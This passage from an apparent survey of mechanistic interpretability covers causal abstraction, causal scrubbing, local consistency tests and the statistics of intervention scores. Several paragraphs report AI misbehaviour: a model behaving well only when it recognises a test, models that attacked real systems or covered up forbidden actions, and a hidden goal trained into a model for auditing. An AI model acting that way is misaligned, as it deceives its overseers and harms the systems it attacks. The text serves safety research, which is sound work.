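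*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies a narrower kind of ambiguity. Some methods for learning features recover the group of coordinates, or block, that belongs to a concept but leave the individual coordinates within it undetermined, a property called block identifiability. For example, two models might both represent the days of the week on a circle in a plane but orient the circle differently. Changing only the first coordinate would then mean something different in each model, even though setting both coordinates to each model's own position for Tuesday would mean the same thing.

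Their theorem generalises this example. It assumes that a constructive abstraction already holds, that each block stands for exactly one concept, that interventions replace whole blocks, and that researchers update the matching of blocks to concepts whenever they change the representation. Under these assumptions, every such abstraction still holds after any reversible recoding within blocks, followed by any reordering of coordinates that have the same range of values. Every other recoding breaks at least one such abstraction. For example, recoding the B circuit for the equality task as the D circuit mixes its variables, so reading B2 requires both D1 and D2, and setting B1 requires rewriting a rule.

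A recoding that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose a block has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, and its concept depends only on whether they differ. Flipping both whenever a coordinate from another block is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change the concept. The theorem is about what we can rely on without knowing how concepts depend on coordinates.

In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained autoencoders and found that the effects stayed approximately the same. Together with the theorem, this result is a good reason to ignore differences that lie entirely within blocks when comparing explanations. But the theorem assumes a correct abstraction, so researchers can't use it to check whether they chose the right blocks. It also doesn't make the two XOR algorithms equivalent, since neither algorithm's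 pair of variables determines the other's.

### Prediction, control and the actual mechanism

The remaining reply is to accept several explanations, and there is a practical reason to do so in the five-neuron network. To make the network compute "A or B" instead of XOR, an engineer can hold m at 0, which in the first algorithm means forcing "not both" to be true. To make it respond only to "A without B", the engineer can use the second algorithm and hold q at 0. Neither algorithm has a variable that would make the other's edit as easy.

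Philosophers of science use the term explanatory pluralism for accepting several explanations of the same thing. Usually the explanations have different purposes or describe different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues ruled out this kind of coexistence by keeping the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. They mention a closer parallel from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. The parallel is imperfect because researchers can inspect and change any part of a neural network. A network that had only p and q in its hidden layer would have no m for the engineer to hold at 0, so the two algorithms differ in more than notation.

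On a pragmatic view, an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this resolves the dispute over interpretability illusions, because DAS's explanations are useful even if the intervention activates a dormant path. That conclusion seems premature, because an explanation can help people control a network without helping them predict it. The maps in *Parasite Features* gave some control over Pythia's verbs through the subject's gender, but Pythia doesn't choose its verbs by gender on ordinary sentences.

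In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explain that they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and now choose projects by their likely use for AI safety. They measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete problems with a checkable result that stand in for the real goal. They think ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by such results too, rather than by how closely a substitute reproduces a network's activations. One of their reasons is that networks compensate for damage, which makes causal interventions hard to interpret.

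Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the best direction by comparing the activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that "partial understanding sufficed".

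The rise from 0% to 8% after the intervention was enough to show that the original result was unreliable, but the meaning of the 8% is less clear. If the intervention only stopped the model from recognising the test, 8% estimates how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. If the intervention also disrupted something else, such as the model's tendency to refuse, the figure might be partly a side effect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges this difficulty. Both explanations predict the same rise in the test, but they have different implications for the model in use, so the practical question depends on how the intervention worked.

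Well-chosen proxy tasks can address this. In one experiment that the DeepMind team recommends as an example to follow, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A wrong explanation fails such a test even if it is useful for something else. The team also counts any falsifiable prediction from a proposed mechanism as a possible proxy task, for instance that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. On this reading, the pragmatic view mainly requires claims about mechanisms to predict something new, which people who want to understand the actual mechanism should also want.

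The two sides disagree about what research to fund. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that focusing on impact and results within ten years leads people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so the methods that score well survive, whether or not they produced any understanding.

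Cammarata is more hopeful about the ambitious programme and wants researchers to run many experiments directly on a network's own neurons and circuits. They would not have to choose a dictionary, but they could still find rival explanations, because the tens of thousands of circuit interpretations of the XOR network were already in terms of single neurons.

Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team mainly aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal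 less than it used to. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation led to its decision. Although their aims are practical, investigators can't treat incompatible explanations as equally good. If a model covered up an action because it misread its instructions, clearer instructions may fix the problem, but if it was trying to avoid detection, it probably needs different training.

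## Do different tests of a causal hypothesis agree?

If two explanations pass the same test, a researcher can try a different one. The main alternatives to interchange interventions are causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions. All three compare a network with a simple algorithm, but an explanation that passes one can fail another, usually because the tests take different network states into account.

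### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm and compares their answers. Causal scrubbing changes only the network. The researcher makes every replacement that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right, then checks whether the network still behaves as before.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduces the method with a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, activation A records whether the first number is above 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is, while the third number and activation C don't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so in the run on (5, 6, 7) the researcher may replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4). The researcher may replace D in the same way, but not B, because the second number is above 3 only in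 (5, 6, 7). C may take its value from any input.

The full method works backwards from the output and makes all these replacements together. To get a value for D, the researcher picks a new input on which D should be the same, and then computes D from values of A and B that each come from another input. If an earlier activation affects the output along several paths, each path gets its own copy, and the copies can come from different inputs. One of Redwood's experiments combined up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researcher then averages a measure of performance over many scrubbed runs and compares this average with the intact network's.

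Redwood applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The basic hypothesis is that three attention heads each check a particular property of the string, such as whether it has as many opening as closing parentheses. On a scale where the intact network scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%, the hypothesis scored 88% with an added account of how two of the heads work, 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. In a second experiment, on how a two-layer model continues repeated text, a simple hypothesis scored 35%, and one that let information flow along several more paths scored 86%.

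A causal scrubbing score of 72% is hard to interpret. One of the method's developers later said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A high score can also be misleading. If a hypothesis omits a component that works against the right answer, scrubbing that component improves performance, which can hide the harm from other omissions. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It identified correct hypotheses and measured how wrong others were, but they also found limitations.

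Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions sometimes give the same score. In the hand-built equality network, the claim that h₁ alone holds B1 had an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 11/16. To scrub the same claim, the researcher takes h₁ from an input with the same B1 and h₂ from a random input. If the first pair is equal, h₁ is 0 and the network still treats the pair as equal when h₂ is 0, which happens 3/4 of the time. If the pair is unequal, the network treats it as unequal when either unit is 1, which happens 5/8 of the time. The average is again 11/16. The scores match because an interchange intervention also combines h₁ from one input with h₂ from another.

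### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstractions come from work by Erik Jenner, whose *Research agenda* aims at a formal theory of partial descriptions of a computation. Here the researcher uses an explicit map τ from activations to the algorithm's variables, and checks each step of the algorithm separately. Write a for the activations that correspond to a variable's parents, g for the network's computation of the next activation from them, and f for the algorithm's rule. The condition is

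f(τ(a)) = τ(g(a)).

This is the consistency condition of causal abstraction, applied one step at a time. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), for example, the equality network's first hidden layer is also (1, 0, 1, 0). Translating this layer gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, from which the circuit computes C = 1. Running the network forward from there gives Y = 0, which also translates to C = 1.

In practice, the researcher would usually learn the map τ, and an explanation passes if any suitable map exists. The map must not relabel the final answer, or it could turn every answer into the same one and leave nothing to explain.

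| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | The network and the algorithm | The network only | Nothing beyond the parents of the step being checked |
| Source of the values | Any input | Inputs that agree on the algorithm's variable, or any input for parts that don't matter | One input for all the parents, or a separate one for each |
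| What should hold | The two outputs match | Average performance stays the same | Each single step matches after translation |

Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) put the three tests into a common framework in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*. They point out that full causal abstraction would follow if the local condition held exactly for every possible activation. The tests can disagree because researchers check only some activations and tolerate some error.

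### Three explanations that divide the tests

Suppose a network receives x, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It copies x into two units, u and v, and outputs their average. Now suppose someone explains the network without mentioning v, by claiming that the output is a copy of u.

The explanation fails both tests. With x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source, swapping u gives an output of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, but the explanation predicts 1. The prediction is right only when base and source are the same, so the IIA is 50%. In causal scrubbing, u keeps its value and v comes from a random input. The output is then off by 0.5 half of the time, which raises the average squared error from 0 to 0.125.

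Yet the explanation passes the local test, because u and v are equal on any single input, so the output equals u. The tests disagree because of an assumption about which states count. If only states from ordinary runs matter, leaving out u or v is harmless because they never differ. But if the researcher takes u and v from separate inputs, the explanation fails the local test too.

In the same network, whether the explanation passes causal scrubbing depends on the measure. If the researcher scrubs v but records the average output instead of the average error, the explanation passes, because the average output is 0.5 both before and after scrubbing. The runs that come out too high cancel those that come out too low.

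The adding network from the first section gives the opposite pattern. Its first hidden unit holds i + j, but the output doesn't depend on it. Suppose an explanation describes the sum correctly but also claims that this unit holds the larger of i and j, and that the rest of the network doesn't use it. Swapping or scrubbing the unit never changes the output, so the explanation passes both tests that compare only outputs. But it fails the local test, because no map can recover the larger digit from the unit's value. The unit holds 4 for the digits 1 and 3 and also for 2 and 2, but the larger digit is 3 in the first case and 2 in the second.

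Only causal scrubbing accepts a third explanation, in which every unit of a network stores a complete copy of everything before it. Two different inputs would then never give a variable the same value, so the method permits no replacements and performance can't fall. The explanation fails the other tests because it predicts that the network will output a copy of its input instead of an answer.

| Explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local test on single inputs |
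|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions one of two identical units | Fails | Fails, if the measure is squared error | Passes |
| Gives an unused unit a false role | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Has every unit store everything | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Jenner and colleagues conclude that any explanation that is a full causal abstraction also passes interchange interventions and the local test. They suspect that no other guarantees hold between the methods, though they had not written out a counterexample for every pair. Causal scrubbing can reject even a full abstraction because it copies the graph's nodes separately for each path, which allows mixtures of inputs that no intervention on the original graph produces.

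Small errors also affect the tests differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, using 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation in 32-bit numbers. The local error at each step is small, but the rounding errors grow, and after enough steps the two simulations are far apart. An output-based test would then reject an explanation that most people would call almost perfect.

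Requiring an explanation to pass every test would make explanations harder to find or force them to be larger. Jenner argues that it's unclear how much the extra strictness helps an explanation hold on new inputs. Someone who plans to edit a network's activations has a good reason to test effects on the final output. For someone who only wants to predict the network's behaviour on ordinary text, it may not matter if an explanation leaves out a duplicate, but one that gives an unused unit a false role could become a problem if further training put the unit to use.

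### Jørgensen's puzzle

All of these tests depend on the inputs the researcher supplies. In *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen describes a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The network copies x₁ into a middle unit m and copies m to the output, so x₂ has no effect. Suppose that the only input pairs that ever occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

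Suppose an algorithm copies its only input, Z, to a middle variable and then to the output. This account is correct if Z stands for x₁, but a researcher might match Z with x₂ instead.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Intervention | Network's output | Prediction with Z = x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Set m to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | Set m to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 1 | 0 |
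| 0, 1 | None | 0 | 1 |

On the two permitted inputs, the false explanation predicts every output and every value of m, with and without interventions. It therefore counts as a valid causal abstraction, even though it attributes the output to an input that has no effect. The mistake is visible only in the last two rows.

Jørgensen argues against treating the two explanations as equivalent as long as x₁ and x₂ are equal, because interpretability is supposed to tell us how an algorithm works so that we can predict what it will do elsewhere. An explanation that names the wrong cause fails at this even before anyone tries a new input.

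One commenter argued that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. If an explanation fits a network on a finite set of inputs, we can build a second network that behaves the same on those inputs but differently on one other, by adding a rule that applies only to that input. Tests on the original inputs can't distinguish the two networks. Jørgensen agreed and found this unsurprising, but thought that researchers should work out which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The puzzle, however, was meant to show that an abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on the inputs it covers.

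Another commenter suggested that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, here "x₁ = x₂". Networks do learn shortcuts that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and we may want to explain the typical cases. Jørgensen agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism. This seems right, because we would know when to trust the predictions, but the explanation would still have the wrong input as the cause.

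Stating the conditions under which an explanation holds is still useful, and researchers can look for those conditions systematically. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the behavior of pairs of inputs under interchange interventions to divide inputs into regions where an explanation does well or badly. In the puzzle, however, both permitted inputs would fall in the good region, so the method could discover the condition only if the data included an input that violated it.

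The puzzle's test changes only the middle variable. If the researcher also swapped x₂ by itself from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the network would receive (0, 1) and output 0, while the explanation predicts 1. Causal scrubbing would produce the same input if the hypothesis listed the inputs separately, because it would treat x₁ as irrelevant and resample it. Both methods can catch the error, but only by giving the network an input that isn't permitted.

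That is easy with two bits, but harder when two properties always occur together in the available text and nobody has thought to separate them. Redwood Research concedes that causal scrubbing can't distinguish perfectly correlated features, so a researcher could mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other.

### When no experiment can refute a model

A failed prediction counts against a model only if the researcher performed the intervention that the model describes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show how this requirement can make a model impossible to refute. They start with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia about two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 1.

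Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries something else, and this time B is 5 and A varies as before, which Sofia takes as confirmation.

But Sofia would have rejected any other result. Suppose that B actually causes A. Setting B to 5 would then shift A's average to 2.5, given the numbers in the dialogue, and Sofia would again say that Omar had interfered with A. By her rule, Omar has set B alone only if A's distribution stays the same, so her prediction is true by definition, whichever variable causes the other.

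Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general result for causal Bayesian networks, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents and an intervention replaces some of these distributions. If an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the result the model predicts, then every model that fits the data collected without interventions also passes every experiment that uses interventions.

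The obvious response is to choose a better rule for what counts as an intervention. But four reasonable requirements lead straight back to the circular one:

1. If an action has exactly the effects the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the model includes.
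4. An action that creates dependencies the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

To see why, suppose an action counts as intervention d. By the fourth requirement, its result is compatible with the graph. We can then describe another intervention, d′, that sets every variable to its observed distribution. By the third requirement, adding d′ to the model changes nothing about d. By the first requirement, the action also counts as d′. By the second, d and d′ must have the same predicted effects. The action therefore had the effects predicted for d, and a mismatch was impossible.

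We can refute a model only if we give up one of the requirements. In a simplified version of the total-cholesterol example, heart disease rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL. A model based only on total cholesterol, fitted to the uncorrected data, predicts that raising the total by 1 raises heart disease by 0.5, but an action that raises LDL by 1 raises heart disease by 2. Under the circular rule, this action doesn't count as an intervention on total cholesterol alone, so the result doesn't refute the model. The result does refute the model if we drop the first requirement and count as an intervention any action that gives total cholesterol the right distribution while heart disease still depends on it.

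We could also count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but then we need a measure of simplicity. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine three positions on the left, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and a model which predicts that going left gives a reward of +1 two-thirds of the time. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a position at random, the model is right. If it is to walk to the nearest position, and that position has the −1, the reward is always −1 and the model is wrong.

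### Setting a variable through a learned map

Neural networks avoid part of this problem. Causal abstraction translates low-level interventions into high-level ones, but this assumes that we already know which actions are low-level interventions. Using a more detailed model to identify them raises the same question about that model. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this regress stops at a network's activations, because engineers built the network as a causal model and nobody can reasonably dispute what it means to set an activation such as h₁ to 0. They consider neural networks an exception among the systems scientists study.

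Even with a correct translation, an intervention can be described too narrowly. Suppose X is a random number from 1 to 4, and a high-level model represents these values as two independent binary digits (00, 01, 10 and 11). This abstraction is valid, and setting X to 1 sets both digits to 0. Someone who notices only that the second digit is now 0 might wrongly expect the first to remain random. Similarly, copying the equality network's whole hidden layer from another input sets both B1 and B2, but could be mistaken for an intervention on B1 alone.

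The exception also doesn't cover high-level variables that a researcher defines with a learned map. We can set any activation in Llama directly, but no activation is labelled "carry". A change to the activations counts as setting the carry to 0 only because the map translates it that way. When a swap gives the wrong answer during distributed alignment search (DAS), the procedure adjusts the map so that a different change counts as the intervention. This is much like Sofia's response to Omar.

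The resemblance is weaker once training ends. The finished map determines in advance which change to make on a new input, and the network may then give an answer the algorithm didn't predict. For example, the map for indirect objects in a randomly initialised Pythia model failed when the names changed. A test on new inputs can therefore refute only the combination of the algorithm and that map. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly treats the translation between interventions as part of the explanation being evaluated.

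A researcher can still defend the algorithm after a failed test by training a more flexible map, like the one Sutter and colleagues used to find an apparent carry variable in Llama. But if every failure leads to a more flexible map, the reasoning becomes circular again, because under mild conditions an unrestricted map fits any algorithm for the task. The researcher therefore has to choose the allowed maps before seeing the results. Failure with all of them then counts against the algorithm, assuming the network's encoding is one that those maps can capture.

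## What evidence justifies a causal reading?

A researcher who chooses the allowed maps in advance and then gets a high score has ruled out one kind of mistake. But the test may still have been too easy, or a rival algorithm may score just as well. Each step in the table below guards against a different error, but none guards against all of them.

| Step | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
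|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its scope | Reporting a result about a few prompts as a fact about the model | A precise claim that is false |
| 2. Name rival algorithms | A high score that a rival also gets | A rival that nobody thought of |
| 3. Fix the class of maps in advance | Making the map more flexible until it fits | A variable encoded in a form those maps can't capture |
| 4. Test on new kinds of input | A map that has memorised particular names or words | A false link between two real features, such as food and sentiment |
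| 5. Compare with random networks | A score that the method would give almost any network | A wrong algorithm that fits only the trained network |
| 6. Test necessity as well as sufficiency | A component that can change the answer but isn't needed for it | A component whose backup takes over when it is removed |
| 7. Check that patched states are normal | An unnatural state that activates a dormant path | A false match that produces normal-looking states |
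| 8. Vary one key assumption | A result that depends on a single choice | An error common to every version tried |

The first three steps have to come before the researcher sees any results, because otherwise the results may influence them.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Suppose a researcher copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another, and the answer usually changes as predicted. This shows that the swap has that effect on the prompts tested. A researcher who calls the copied part "the model's equality mechanism" is claiming much more, including that nothing else in the model does the same job.

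*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the causal ladder, a scheme associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl in which each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below it. The paper's example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
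|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new ways of tricking the model |
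| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, but a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time. Claims about concepts such as refusal or honesty are harder to verify, because the researcher first has to show which activations represent the concept.

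To see how often researchers claim more than their methods support, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They rated each claim twice, assigning one rung to its method and one to its wording. For example, "the circuit" counts as counterfactual language because it suggests that no other circuit would do, while activation patching is only an interventional method. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims (95% interval of about 44% to 63%). When they excluded gaps due only to a definite article or a conventional verb, the figure fell to 47%.

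A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations. Seven models then repeated the classification and agreed only moderately on the size of the gaps. The study also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. The result therefore describes how a reader could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

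### What a score of 90% means

Suppose a trained network does the equality task, and the B circuit correctly predicts its answer after 180 of 200 swaps. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90%, but another 200 swaps would probably give a slightly different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a share p of n trials succeeds, the ends of the interval are

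[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In this case, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. It assumes that the swaps are independent random draws from the population that the claim is about. If all 200 come from five sentence templates, the interval says little about how the network handles a sixth.

As before, the baseline is the score for swapping nothing, which is about 50% because the circuit predicts no change in about half of the swaps. If the network gave the right answer in all 100 swaps where the circuit predicts no change, it was right in only 80 of the 100 where its answer should have changed, a success rate of 80% with an interval of 71% to 87%. The same total could also come from a network that made every required change and 20 unwanted ones, which would suggest that the patch disturbs something besides B1. It is therefore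 better to report the two rates separately.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests whether an intervention changes only what it should, using questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Swapping the part of the model's internal state that represents a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the continent. Half of the questions are about the swapped attribute, and the other half are about attributes that should stay the same. Replacing the whole state at the city's name makes the required changes but also many unwanted ones. This crude method averaged 45% to 53% across layers, while distributed alignment search (DAS) averaged 57% to 75%.

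A rival algorithm is another useful baseline. Suppose a rival variable makes the same prediction as B1 for 180 of the 200 swaps. On the other 20, the B circuit is right 14 times and the rival 6 times, for overall scores of 90% and 86%. Tossing a fair coin 20 times would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so the data barely favour the B circuit. The two algorithms agree on 90% of random swaps, so choosing swaps on which they disagree would be more efficient than adding more random ones. If there are no such swaps, as with the two algorithms for exclusive-or, the researcher needs a different kind of experiment.

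### Stopping when the score looks good

The Wilson interval is valid only if the researcher decides on the number of trials beforehand, but researchers often watch the score as results come in and stop when it looks good enough. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee addresses this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and there is at least a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true value. The researcher can therefore stop at any time without making the interval invalid.

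In the simplest version, the interval after n trials is the observed average plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

Here δₙ is the largest chance of error allowed at the nth look, and these chances add up to 5% over all possible looks. For 180 successes in 200 trials, the margin is 19 percentage points, so the lower end of the interval is 71%. If the researcher had fixed the number of trials at 200 in advance, the margin would have been 9.6 points.

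Asiaee also uses a method that gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that average. If the average is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method rules out every average for which the gambler reaches 20 units. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

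The guarantee requires scores that lie between 0 and 1, or are clipped to that range, and independent draws from a stated population of inputs and interventions. A researcher may sample more heavily from interventions that seem likely to fail, but must then weight the results to represent the original population. A researcher who tries many circuits and reports the best one must also correct for that selection.

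How closely a simplified network matches the original depends heavily on the population of interventions tested. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units that varied the most. In each test, every kept unit had the same chance of taking its value from another image. When that chance was 10%, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 trials were enough to certify agreement above 90%. When it was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are statistically sound, but a reader who sees only the 99% will overestimate how well the two networks agree when more units are changed.

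Asiaee also tested circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Restoring three Name Mover heads to their values from the clean run recovered 96.4% of the model's preference for the right name, compared with 97.2% for 13 heads. This doesn't show that three heads do the task alone, because their restored outputs already include what earlier heads computed. Because the scores are clipped, a patch that pushes the preference far beyond its normal level also counts as a perfect recovery. More generally, Asiaee says that the method addresses how precisely we know a score (estimation), not whether we can infer the network's causal structure from it (identification).

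### Explanations of random networks

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show whether a method would find the same explanation in almost any network. In the dead-salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. The team deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, which would remove most such correlations. Without that correction, 20 independent tests at that level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

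A probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to attribute to luck. A random network still receives real words and mixes them in a consistent way, so positive and negative reviews produce different activations. The probe's success shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the network learned to compute it during training.

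For such cases, Méloux and colleagues propose repeating the whole analysis on B random versions of the network. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. In the equality example, the researcher would have to train a new alignment map for each random network, because reusing the original map would understate the random networks' scores. If the best of the 20 reached 85%, the trained network's 90% would be statistically significant but only 5 points higher.

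Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three earlier kinds of probing result, using 100 random networks each time:

- Probes for the sentiment of reviews beat guessing in every layer of trained BERT, but in no layer were they significantly better than probes on random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than on random networks only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the vectors that represent individual words.
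- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places, in a Pythia model, already explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on it, and the difference was clearly significant by the end.

These results show how much of a probe's success we can attribute to the trained network's processing, but not that the other layers lack the information. That amount depends on what the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers, as in the experiment on places, tests what those layers add. Randomising everything also removes what the model learned about individual words. A partly trained network can also serve as a control, and shuffling the labels tests whether the probe is fitting noise.

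A random network is a weak control for claims about algorithms because it can't do the task. An incorrect algorithm may fit the trained network better than the random one simply because it predicts the right answers when nothing is swapped. A second network that solves the task in a known but different way would be a more informative control. If the proposed algorithm fits that network equally well, the test doesn't distinguish between the two methods.

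A causal reading can also be tested on new kinds of input. The non-linear map that had aligned a random Pythia model with an algorithm for IOI failed this test, but the nonsense rule about food and sentiment passed it.

Méloux and colleagues regard removing such false findings as a low bar. They would treat every explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network that answers causal questions about it. The researcher has to state which questions it should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. An explanation e then has an average error of

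L(e) = E[D(network's answer, e's answer)],

where D measures the difference between two answers and the average is over the chosen questions. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, then L is 1 − IIA. When several explanations have the same lowest error, the researcher should report all of them instead of picking one. This doesn't prevent someone from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it makes the choice visible to readers.

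### Necessity, normal states and changed assumptions

Méloux and colleagues give an example in which the choice of tests determines which circuits seem correct. An input X is 0 or 1, A and B both copy it, and the output is "A or B". With B ablated to zero, a circuit with only A still gives the right output for both inputs. A circuit with only B does equally well, as does one with both, and preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. But if we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the circuit without A predicts 0. The same intervention on B rules out the circuit without B, so only the circuit with both passes both tests.

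In this network, A alone is sufficient for the right answer but not necessary. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful patch is often reported as if it showed both. They recommend testing for sufficiency with denoising and for necessity with noising. The necessity test raised doubts about the apparent carry variable in Llama, because the model still added almost perfectly without it. Because a backup can hide a component's importance, researchers should remove the component together with its likely backups before concluding that it is unnecessary.

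If the patch works, the state it produces should also resemble the states that the network naturally reaches when the variable has the new value and everything else is unchanged. As the gender and verb example showed, it isn't enough that the state could occur for *some* input. This comparison depends on correctly identifying what "everything else" includes, so a close match doesn't prove that the patch changed only the variable.

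Finally, the researcher should change one important assumption, such as the replacement value in an ablation or the measure of success, while keeping the others fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* reports a test of this kind, which compared three ways of scoring disagreement. Their results were statistically indistinguishable when each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped. At 50%, counting changed answers gave a score of 67%, while comparing the full output probabilities gave 58%, and the confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

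### Benchmarks and their limits

Benchmarks can test the methods themselves, but only some include a known answer that the methods should find. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for finding circuits and another for finding causal variables. In the circuit track, Mueller and colleagues compare methods across many circuit sizes, so that no method wins because of one favorable size. They measure how much of the full model's preference for the correct output each circuit recovers, as a percentage, and calculate the average distance from 100%.

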